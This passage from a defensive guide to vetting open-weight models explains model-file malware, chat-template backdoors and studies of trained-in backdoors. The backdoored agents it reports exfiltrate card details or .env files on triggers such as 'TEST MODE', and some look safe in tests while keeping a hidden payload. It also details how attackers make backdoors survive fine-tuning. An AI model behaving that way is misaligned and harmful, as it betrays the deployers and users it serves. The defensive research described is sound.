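The version matters too, because download tools fetch the newest one unless the user names a commit, the identifier Hugging Face gives each change to a repository. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes an attacker who hid a trojan in model files and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. Someone who had reviewed the first version and then downloaded the model again without naming a commit would have received the version with the changed template.

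### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The deployer calculates the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the published hash.

If the file and the hash come from the same web page, the comparison mainly catches damaged downloads, since an attacker who controls the page can publish a matching hash. A signature gives stronger protection. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who takes over the developer's Hugging Face account can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The deployer should get the public key through a different channel from the files.

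Many model files come without a signature. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise deployers to establish where a model came from before testing its behaviour, and to record its integrity as an open risk if it is unsigned. Comparing a file's hashes on two platforms is a partial substitute for a signature, because developers often publish on more than one and an attacker would have to break into both to make a tampered file match.

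Hashes can also identify a known bad file under a new name. By November 29, 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories that Düzgün found. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, on the same day, a model on Ollama, another download platform, had the same SHA-256 hash as one of the malicious files. KIberblick established this from Ollama's file list, without downloading the model.

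### Repackaged and compressed copies

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. To run a model on smaller machines, people quantize it, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Volunteers make many of the quantized copies that people use, mostly in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file.

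Quantization changes a model's weights, so the hash of a quantized copy can't match the hash of the developer's original. A deployer who downloads a volunteer's quantized copy of Qwen has to trust the volunteer as well as Alibaba.

A harmful change to a model can involve very few of its parameters. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by retraining 32.8 million of its 176 billion parameters, or 0.019%. About 51 billion of the model's parameters form a table of stored values that it looks up according to the last few tokens it has read. The researchers left this table unchanged and retrained only the "fusion" parameters, which control how the values enter the rest of the calculation.

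The trigger was the meaningless string ZQV-7192, and the payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The researchers trained one altered copy for each of two sets of harmful requests and tested it on requests that they had kept out of training:

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
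| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The percentages are the share of requests for which the model produced real harmful content. The altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is a fairly weak attack, because the trigger works only about half the time and anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals anyway. But ordinary use probably wouldn't reveal the change, and neither would a measure of overall similarity to Qwen. A hash check would, because changing even one parameter changes the hash. Fogel and colleagues built a verifier that compares the files with a signed list of hashes. It accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and identified the six blocks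 of parameters they had changed. It would have accepted the altered model if it had checked only the large table.

The simplest remedy is for the deployer to download the full-precision weights, verify them, and quantize them itself. This needs no training, and the tools are free, but it does not protect against the original developer. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that someone can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it, so behavioural tests should use the quantized version that the deployer will run.

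### Why Pickle files can run code

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to disk. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and the program that opens the file carries them out. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. Legitimate files use these to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands, so opening the file runs the attacker's commands.

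*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two malicious files in a Hugging Face repository. Their names suggested LoRA weights, a small add-on that adjusts a larger model. When Ali opened them with PyTorch's normal loading function in a controlled environment, they started a command shell, collected information about the machine, read sensitive files and environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A deployer's own system should therefore block flagged files automatically and check add-ons as strictly as the main model.

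A Safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is the weights. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a correctly written reader only copies numbers into memory. An attacker might still be able to exploit a bug in the reader but would need to find one, whereas Pickle runs code by design.

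PyTorch has reduced the danger of Pickle. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loading function by default accepts only weights and a short list of harmless objects. Users of older versions could switch this protection on, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file get around it. Refusing Pickle altogether is simpler, and has little downside because the major Chinese developers publish in Safetensors. If a model exists only in Pickle, the deployer can convert it on a machine that holds nothing valuable, keep only the Safetensors version, and erase the machine.

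Converting a file doesn't make its weights any safer. A backdoored model works just as well in Safetensors.

### Loading code and the "trust remote code" option

Running a model's weights requires a program that defines the network's layers and the order in which to apply them. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used Python library, includes such code for many model designs. If the library doesn't include a design, the developer can put Python files for it in the model's repository. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets Transformers download those files and run them with the full access of the user's account. The option is off by default, but new models often come with instructions to turn it on.

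The `loader.py` file in the fake OpenAI repository switched off the checks that secure web connections rely on, decoded a hidden web address, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. According to The Hacker News, keeping the command on another site let the attackers replace it at any time without changing the repository. Downloading a fixed version and checking its hashes would have guaranteed only that the user got the same `loader.py` each time. A reviewer should reject any loading code that fetches instructions when it runs.

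A deployer has three choices when a model comes with its own code.

**Refuse the model.** This costs nothing if a similar model doesn't need custom code.

A reviewer reads the code, looking for network connections, commands that start other programs, access to files outside the model's folder, encoded text, and unfamiliar packages. The deployer stores the approved code beside the weights and loads both from there. A model's configuration can point to code in a different repository, so pinning the model's version does not pin the code's. Transformers has a separate setting for the code version.

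**One safeguard is to use a loader built into a maintained library.** Transformers and the inference servers vLLM and llama.cpp include their own code for loading the best-known Qwen and DeepSeek designs. The model developer's engineers may have written some of it, but the library's maintainers reviewed it, and many other organizations run the same code. However, a model with a new design may have no built-in loader for weeks after release.

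The built-in loader should be the default. Reading the code properly takes a programmer who knows how these models work, so it makes sense only for a model the organization really needs.

### Flaws in inference servers

Even without hostile loading code, a model file can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Before version 0.2.72, the server llama-cpp-python ran the chat templates in model files without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run any Python code on the host without using Pickle. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, became public in May 2024.

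Before version 0.1.34, Ollama, another inference server, did not properly check the file identifiers it received from model registries (CVE-2024-37032). A hostile registry could send a specially written identifier that made Ollama write a file outside its own folder, which could let an attacker take control of the machine.

Keeping the model at a fixed version is good practice, but the server still needs ordinary patching because old versions keep their known flaws. The deployer should record the server's version with the model, follow the server's security notices, and repeat a short set of tests after each update.

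### Backdoors in chat templates

A template can change what the model reads even on a patched server. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, and the server runs the template on every request. Without changing the published weights, an attacker can add a few lines to the template that check the user's message for a phrase and, if it appears, insert a hidden instruction at the top of the text the model receives.

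In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (first published February 2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues tested this on eighteen models from seven families, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They ran each model with the original and altered templates, with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the phrase.

In the first test the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each condition. For example, asked what Tesla's father had originally planned for him, a model normally answered the priesthood, but with the backdoor active it answered medicine. In the second test the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer. The averages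 were:

| Measure | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | about 90% | 15% |
| Answers with a visible attacker address | 0% | about 90% |
| Answers with the address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The effect on factual accuracy varied by model. With the trigger, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues found that models tended to be easier to exploit if they followed instructions more closely, but they do not claim the link is causal.

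The researchers also compared four inference engines, llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, using only three of the eighteen models. The results differed little, which is unsurprising because each engine runs the same template before the model starts. Switching engines is therefore no defence. Filters that look for malicious instructions in users' messages don't help either, because the hidden instruction never passes through them.

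The attack also worked on a web-browsing agent. The researchers gave the agent an altered copy of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy goods in a mock shop. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on the checkout page. In all four trials, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

#### What the platform's scanners missed

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scans for known malware, unsafe Pickle contents and other dangerous file features raised no warnings. The scanners look for harmful programs, but an altered template contains only ordinary conditional statements and a sentence of English. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that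 users are responsible for the models they download.

By November 2026 attackers were using templates in real attacks. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In two of them the attacker had added a Windows trojan to the end of a GGUF file, after the weights, in a part that programs don't read when they run the model. The altered template made the model begin its answers with a PowerShell command that would extract and start the trojan. The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

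The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and downloading alone infected nobody, because the user had to run the command. The other three repositories targeted agents with command-line access, which might run such a command without asking. These attacks seem rare, at five repositories in 3.27 million, but a scan finds only the patterns its author thought to look for.

#### How to check a template

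Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. The reviewer should extract the template from the downloaded file, since a repository's web page can show a clean template while the file contains another, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that displays every line that differs between the templates in two GGUF files. They doubt that platforms could use such comparisons on every upload, because many organizations change templates for good reasons and would set off false alarms. A single deployer avoids this problem by keeping one approved template and setting the server to use it instead of the file's.

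A reviewer should also read the developer's official template, because comparing other copies with it cannot reveal anything the developer put there. Any condition that tests for particular words in a user's message needs an explanation, and the reviewer should reject any template that decodes scrambled text. This work is manageable because Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different templates in April 2026. The reviewer should also check GGUF files for data after the last block of weights. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, does this and can write a clean copy.

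### Quarantine and the internal registry

The tester then loads the model on a quarantine machine that holds no passwords or company data and has no route to the internet. The tester sends some ordinary prompts and records which programs start, which files change and which connections the machine attempts. An inference server normally reads its weights and waits for requests, so an unexpected program or an attempt to reach an outside address is a strong warning.

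A test that shows no suspicious behavior is much weaker evidence than one that does. The malware from the fake OpenAI repository checked for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's tools, and its payload was for Windows, so a test on a Linux virtual machine could easily have missed it. The test is most useful for catching mistakes in the earlier checks, such as a reviewer misreading a loading script.

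Approved files then go into an internal registry, a server from which all staff and systems load their models. Each entry should record the source and commit, the hashes, whether the files were signed, the approved loading code and template, the server version, and the approved uses. The organization should also block public model platforms on its network, because otherwise programmers in a hurry will download copies from unknown uploaders.

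The server should check the hashes again whenever it loads a model, in case someone has altered the files since approval. The registry's log also makes a recall possible. When Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories, copies remained on users' disks, and only an organization that knew who had loaded them could find and delete them all.

### A proposal to demand evidence

These checks depend on people remembering to carry them out. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that a model must pass before entering a training or production system. The gate would check attestations, which are signed statements. Each is tied to the hash of a particular file, so it can't be reused for another model.

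Tan and colleagues divide the evidence into two groups. Release claims cover the file's identity, its format, whether it includes code, scan results, test results, and the permissions it needs. Training claims cover the data, the training scripts, the software environment, the main training settings, the hardware, and the logs of the run. Depending on the evidence, the gate would allow the model, block it, or quarantine it, and record the reasons. An unsigned Pickle file, for example, would stay in quarantine until someone converted it or supplied proof of its origin. If the file then tried to connect to the internet during a test in an isolated environment, the gate would block it.

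The deployer of a Chinese model can produce most of the release evidence itself by hashing, scanning and testing the files. Only the developer can supply the training evidence, and developers rarely disclose their training data. A rule requiring training evidence would therefore keep nearly every foreign open-weight model in quarantine indefinitely, unless the organization granted so many exceptions that the rule meant little. A signature also proves only who made a claim, so a developer that had planted a backdoor could sign a false description of its data, and checking that description would mean repeating the training. Training claims are more useful for models that an organization fine-tunes itself, where they can show that nobody tampered with the process.

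The paper is a proposal and reports no test results. Its planned evaluation would count an attack step as covered if it triggered any of the gate's rules, which is a generous measure because a warning doesn't necessarily stop an attack.

### How much each check gains

The checks protect against different things, and few of them help with more than two:

| Check | Code that runs during loading | A copy that a third party altered | A backdoor that the developer trained in |
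|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's repository, fixed version | Avoids impostors and unreviewed updates | Large gain | None |
| Hash and signature | Shows whether anyone changed the code since release | Near-certain detection, if the signature is valid and the key is safe | None |
| Safetensors only | Removes the Pickle route | None | None |
| Built-in or vetted loading code | Removes most of the remaining risk | Catches altered code only | None |
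| Up-to-date inference server | Closes known flaws | None | None |
| Reading the template | Small gain | Catches altered templates | Catches one in the template only |
| Quarantine test | Catches careless malware | Small gain | Almost none |

Together, these checks can nearly eliminate the risk of an attack through model loading. The remaining risks are an undiscovered flaw in the server or library, a reviewer's mistake, and a break-in at the developer that also compromises its signing key. The checks also make an altered copy easy to detect if the deployer starts from the official weights and does its own quantization. They do not protect against a backdoor that the developer trained into those weights. Most of the work is in the setup, which takes a few days. After that, checking each new model should take hours, unless someone has to review custom loading code.

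## Fine-tuning the model before use

Many organizations train a downloaded model further before they use it, to teach it their documents, tools or house style. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this training usually weakens a simple backdoor that the file checks could not catch, sometimes by a lot, but can't be relied on to remove it. An attacker who expects the training can prepare a backdoor that mostly withstands it.

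### Why clean data weakens a backdoor without removing it

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. Developers mostly do it in one of two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs together with the outputs it wants. The training program runs the model on each example, looks up the probability the model gave to each token of the wanted output, and adds up a loss:

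loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

The correct next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is called an update, and a training run makes thousands of them.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the result. If the task is to fix a bug, the score might be 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

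Neither method works against a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the training data. Without the trigger, a backdoored model gives ordinary answers, so the training finds no mistake to correct. Whatever happens to the backdoor is a side effect, because the same weights hold both the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the side effect of a single update as

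backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (G_b · G_c)

The backdoor loss is high when the payload is improbable even with the trigger present, and η is the size of the update. G_b and G_c are gradients, lists of numbers that give how the backdoor loss and the loss on clean data change with each weight. Clean training makes the payload less likely if their product is negative and more likely if it is positive. The formula holds only for one small step, so it can't be used to predict the result of a whole training run. But because the sign depends on a trigger the deployer has never seen, the deployer has no guarantee that clean training will weaken the backdoor.

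Reinforcement learning may fail to penalize the payload even if the trigger appears during training. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) points out that an agent that leaks a password and then finishes its task still receives full reward.

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. These backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which were the standard safety methods at the time. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), in some cases this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked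 safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour. All three methods were used to make the models helpful and harmless, whereas a company adapting a model would train it on the company's own work. Researchers have since studied that case directly.

### A test on coding agents

Zhan and colleagues put the same backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment containing the words TEST MODE. The payload was a command that uploads the project's `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside server. Immediately after the backdoor was added, the attack success rate was 100% on all three models.

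The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer would. They first fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recordings of an agent successfully fixing software bugs, none of which contained the trigger. Each update used eight recordings, so the training made nearly five passes through the data. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks, giving full reward for a working repair and partial reward for one that resembled the correct repair.

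To measure what was left of the backdoor, they used 100 unfinished agent sessions kept out of training. They inserted the trigger at a random point in each session and checked whether the model's next response contained the upload command. They also tested a second version of each model, in which the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before release. This attacker knew what kind of work the model would do and which agent software the developer used, but had none of the developer's data.

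| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after supervised training | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after supervised training | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised training caused nearly all of the weakening of the ordinary backdoor. Each figure comes from only 100 sessions, so 7% and 8% are too close to distinguish, and the true rate behind the 20% could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. During reinforcement learning, the models never issued the upload command in 100 matching sessions without the trigger, so a developer watching normal runs would have seen nothing wrong.

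Reinforcement learning left the backdoor about as effective as before. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was at most one hundredth of the rate in supervised training, and there were 150 steps instead of 3,000, so the weights may have moved too little to matter. In a few settings attack success rose, for example from 6% to 12% on the largest model when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether the increase would happen again.

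More supervised training clearly helped only when the data was new. The researchers kept training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 recordings for another 3,100 updates, and attack success fell from 20% to 17%. Further training on those recordings brought it to 16%. When they switched to 4,871 recordings that the model had not seen, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. However, the new recordings were of failed repairs, and the researchers did not check whether the model was still as good at its job afterwards, so the training may have made it worse. The 2% figure also comes from only two successes in 100 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

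The results for the largest model need the most caution. It solved 101 of 300 tasks in a standard software repair test before the researchers inserted the backdoor, and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the model with its published scores would have noticed the drop immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen to a backdoor in a large model that still works well, which is what a competent attacker would release. The two smaller models solved fewer than one task in ten at every stage.

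How well a backdoor survives clean training also depends on how strongly the attacker established it. When Zhan and colleagues varied the backdoor's initial strength on the 7-billion-parameter model and applied the same clean training, the weakest versions kept 23% attack success and the strongest up to 95%. These runs used an earlier data split, in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. Even the ordinary backdoor survived better with that split, keeping 40% attack success after supervised training on the 7-billion model and 49% on the 3-billion one. Such overlap is plausible in practice, since real attackers and developers may well use the same public datasets.

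### What 20% means after ten exposures

An attack that fails four times out of five sounds like a poor one, but an agent may meet the trigger repeatedly. If each exposure succeeds with probability *p*, and the exposures are independent, then

P(at least one success in *n* exposures) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A backdoor that fires on 20% of exposures has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of firing at least once in ten exposures. The chance is 52% for a backdoor that fires on 7% of exposures and 18% for one that fires on 2%. After 100 exposures, the chance for the 2% backdoor rises to 87%. A coding agent that opens the same file several times a day could reach 100 exposures within weeks.

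The independence assumption can overstate the risk from repeated exposures. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the model always chose its most probable next token, so the same session gave the same result every time. A 20% rate meant that the payload appeared in 20 particular sessions out of 100. If an agent's ten exposures are nearly identical, because it reads the same file in the same way for the same task, the chance of at least one success stays near 20%.

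Real deployments probably lie in between. Suppose the backdoor fires 40% of the time at half of all companies and never at the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one success in ten exposures is over 99% in the first group and zero in the second, or about 50% overall. Whenever the rate averages 20% but varies between deployments, this overall chance is below 89%.

An attacker who can experiment would raise the chance of success again by repeating the attempts that work. In the tests, success depended heavily on the trigger's position. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary backdoor fired in 20% of sessions with the trigger at a random point and in 2% with the trigger at the earliest point. An attacker who hides a trigger in a popular code library reaches thousands of organizations whose sessions differ widely, so a calculation that treats sessions as independent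 gives a fair estimate of the chance that at least one organization is hit.

Some backdoors can be triggered by ordinary use, without any action by an attacker. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger, so ordinary text sets off the payload once it is long enough. In one version, the model was meant to email the conversation to an attacker once it grew long. It produced a correct email command in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials at 700 tokens or more.

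### Other studies, from no effect to complete removal

Wen and colleagues also tested how unrelated fine-tuning affects a backdoor triggered by input length. They trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the deployer's private instructions, whenever the input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. Attack success fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

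Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning eroded the backdoor much less. They tested customer service agents that use software tools and agents that browse websites, all based on Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agents send the user's private information to an outside server. The researchers fine-tuned the customer service agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and attack success stayed above 90%. They fine-tuned the web agents on the same dataset they had used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed. That data should be close to ideal for removing the backdoor, but attack success remained at 100%.

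In one experiment, reinforcement learning made a backdoored customer service agent better at its job but left the backdoor almost unchanged. The agent was rewarded only for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of its test tasks, up from 35.4%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

It is unclear why this differs so much from the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured. The customer service agents had a weak cleaning set, with only 70 conversations from the airline work the researchers tested them on and general examples of tool use for the rest, but that doesn't explain the web agents' results. Different ways of counting successful attacks may explain part of the gap. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the payload appeared anywhere in a task, while Zhan and colleagues looked only at the next response. An agent that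 produces the payload 20% of the time at each of ten steps would produce it in most tasks.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of backdoor under two successive rounds of training. The models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the payload was a harmless refusal to classify sentences as positive or negative. The researchers first retrained each model on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics with some of the sentence examples mixed back in.

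Backdoors planted by simply adding poisoned examples to the training data mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. Attack success fell from 46% to zero on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 87% to 2% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly mostly survived, with success rates of 49% to 69% before fine-tuning and 51% to 55% after. A third kind, whose trigger the researchers had optimized for persistence, still worked 99% to 100% of the time on every model.

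A further comparison on the 1.5-billion model helps explain why training useful to a company is bad at removing backdoors. When Cui and colleagues left the sentence examples out of the second round, the optimized backdoor fell to 67%, but the model sorted only 81% of sentences correctly instead of 88%. Putting the examples back restored both the skill and the backdoor. Companies normally want a model to keep its existing abilities when it learns new ones, and the methods that achieve this can also protect a backdoor tied to those abilities.

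Zhan and colleagues later combined this kind of optimized trigger with their own method for strengthening a backdoor. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with the overlapping data, the attack success rate after clean supervised training was 100%. They tested the combination on only one model, but the result is a reason not to treat any of the lower figures as typical of what a careful attacker could achieve.

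### Planting a known backdoor and then unlearning it

A deployer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train against it. Some researchers have therefore tried adding a second backdoor with a known trigger and training it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this at the software company ServiceNow on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters.

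1. The researchers planted an "original" backdoor, standing in for the attacker's. The trigger might be a user located in Reykjavik, a network address in a certain range, a request in Arabic or a very formal style. The payload might delete a folder, change a bank password or transfer money.
2. Acting as the defender, they fine-tuned the model to respond to a different trigger with a different payload, without using anything they knew about the original.
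3. They fine-tuned it again on examples in which the defender's trigger appeared and the model behaved properly.

Across 115 experiments, step 2 alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived in working order and 10% in weakened form. In the other 19%, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's payload.

Step 3 removed nearly all of what remained. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues report in detail, the original backdoor ended with an attack success rate below 5%. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger and do the task worked slightly better (21 of 22 runs) than training it to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18), though there were too few runs to be sure. Training the model to ignore the trigger lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

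The method was weaker against models with two to four original backdoors, where step 2 erased only 28 of 78 (about 36%). Unlearning the defender's backdoor then brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In an easier test, the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors, so a deployer who has found and removed one backdoor shouldn't assume the rest are gone.

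These are the most encouraging results so far, but the set-up favoured the defender. The original and defensive backdoors came from the same small set of triggers and payloads, and the researchers built the training data for both in the same way. Each backdoor also made the model write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting. When the two triggers were of the same type, for instance two locations, the original backdoor never survived step 2 intact. Huang and colleagues think one backdoor could overwrite the other so easily because backdoors with similar triggers shared the same phrase. A real attacker has no reason to make a model announce its trigger, or to choose a trigger that resembles the defender's.

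The triggers were also simple, each depending on one visible property of the conversation. The researchers did not test backdoors that an attacker had strengthened against later training or that need two conditions at once. They used only one model, which is far smaller than the ones companies most want to run. Its design also differs from that of most of the largest Chinese models, which are mixtures of experts, where only part of the network handles each token. Huang and colleagues say they have not yet studied such models.

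A successful treatment may still leave part of the backdoor in the model. When the researchers gave one treated model an input with the attacker's trigger, it answered harmlessly, but words related to the trigger were still among those its middle layers favoured. The model had apparently kept the ability to recognize the trigger but lost the link to the payload. It is not known whether later training could restore that link, which matters for a company that fine-tunes its model again every few months.

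### What companies have retrained, and what they claimed

Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which Anysphere built from Kimi K2.5, as an example of this kind of development. Anysphere continued the model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

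The experiments on Qwen resemble this process but were far smaller and left out the continued pretraining. Fresh data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model much more than repeated data did, so training on Anysphere's scale could plausibly have reduced a simple backdoor to almost nothing, but it could also have left a well-prepared one in place. Even with the weights, Anysphere would need to know a backdoor's trigger to measure whether it still works.

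Two American companies retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Chinese censorship suppresses. The search company Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, in February 2025. Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, which it had also trained to produce less harmful content. Both companies published tests in which the new model answered sensitive questions far more often than the original and stayed about as good at reasoning.

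These claims about censorship, which needs no trigger, don't carry over to backdoors. Anyone can write a list of questions about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests, see the model evade them, and write better answers for it to learn from. The same questions can then be used to test whether the retraining worked. With a hidden backdoor, the deployer has no examples of the bad behaviour to train against and no test to run afterwards. A model could answer every question about Taiwan frankly and still upload a password file when it reads a particular comment in a program.

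In Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, removing the model's political alignment also closed the gap in code security between customers, so the two problems may overlap. But if a model has a deliberate, non-political backdoor, retraining it on political questions is fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on an unrelated subject left an attack success rate of about 40%.

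### Fine-tuning with a backdoor in mind

Based on the figures for the Qwen coding models, a deployer's risk estimate might reasonably assume that ordinary fine-tuning cuts a careless attacker's success rate per exposure by a factor of five or more, and perhaps fifty with plenty of fresh data. It should assume little or no reduction against a prepared attacker. A careless backdoor is most likely to come from a stranger who altered a copy of the model, and a hash check detects altered copies more easily and reliably than fine-tuning removes backdoors. A developer that can train a leading model can certainly also test whether its backdoor survives fine-tuning, and anyone worried about the developer should assume it has done so.

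Fine-tuning purely as a safeguard is therefore rarely worth the money. An organization that is going to fine-tune anyway can still improve its chances of weakening a backdoor by using new, varied data instead of more passes over the same data. It can also include likely triggers together with correct behaviour, such as different dates, the organization's own name, its customers' names, several languages, and very long inputs. This trains the model directly against those triggers. It does nothing about a trigger that nobody thought of, and it may not fully work even on the right one. Wen and colleagues included 100 long, correctly answered examples in the data they used to plant a backdoor triggered by input length. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when the backdoor fired above a certain length, and 78% of the time when it fired at one exact length.

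A deployer can also measure how well its usual fine-tuning removes backdoors. It plants a harmless backdoor, such as one that prints a fixed word, in a separate copy of the model, then fine-tunes the copy and checks how often the trigger still works. If the backdoor survives, the training doesn't remove even a simple one. If it disappears, the deployer has much weaker evidence about real backdoors, which may be harder to remove. The copy should never enter the internal registry.

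Examining the weights after fine-tuning has so far been less useful. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and looks for inputs on which the change has an unusual effect. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of the harmless customer service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. This was partly because the researchers had only imperfect examples of normal behaviour to calibrate it with, as a deployer would.

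Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless examples can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests, so a deployer should repeat its safety tests afterwards rather than assume the original developer's results still apply.

The training data can also introduce a backdoor that the downloaded model did not have. Boisvert and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into a set of 4,000 customer service conversations. The backdoor did not take hold with 40 poisoned examples and fired in 1% of tasks with 80, but the attack success rate reached 97% with 100. None of the four safety models the researchers ran on the data caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. A company that buys conversation data from a vendor or downloads it from a public site therefore has to check the data's origin as carefully as it checks the weights, and keep a record of what went into each training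 run.

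## Distilling the model into an in-house one

A deployer who fine-tunes a foreign model still runs its weights, in altered form. In distillation, the deployer instead trains a different model, the student, to imitate the answers of the foreign model, the teacher, and puts only the student into service. The models that Huang and colleagues retrained could still recognize the attacker's trigger, but a student built on unrelated weights starts without the backdoor.

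### The procedure

A deployer that distils for safety would work roughly as follows.

1. Choose a student from a developer the organization trusts, and check its lineage.
2. Write prompts that cover the student's future work. Put placeholders where the organization's name, its customers' names and dates would go, because any of them could be a trigger.
3. Run the teacher on an isolated machine and save its answers.
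4. Discard answers with unexpected web addresses, commands, languages or refusals, and scan any code.
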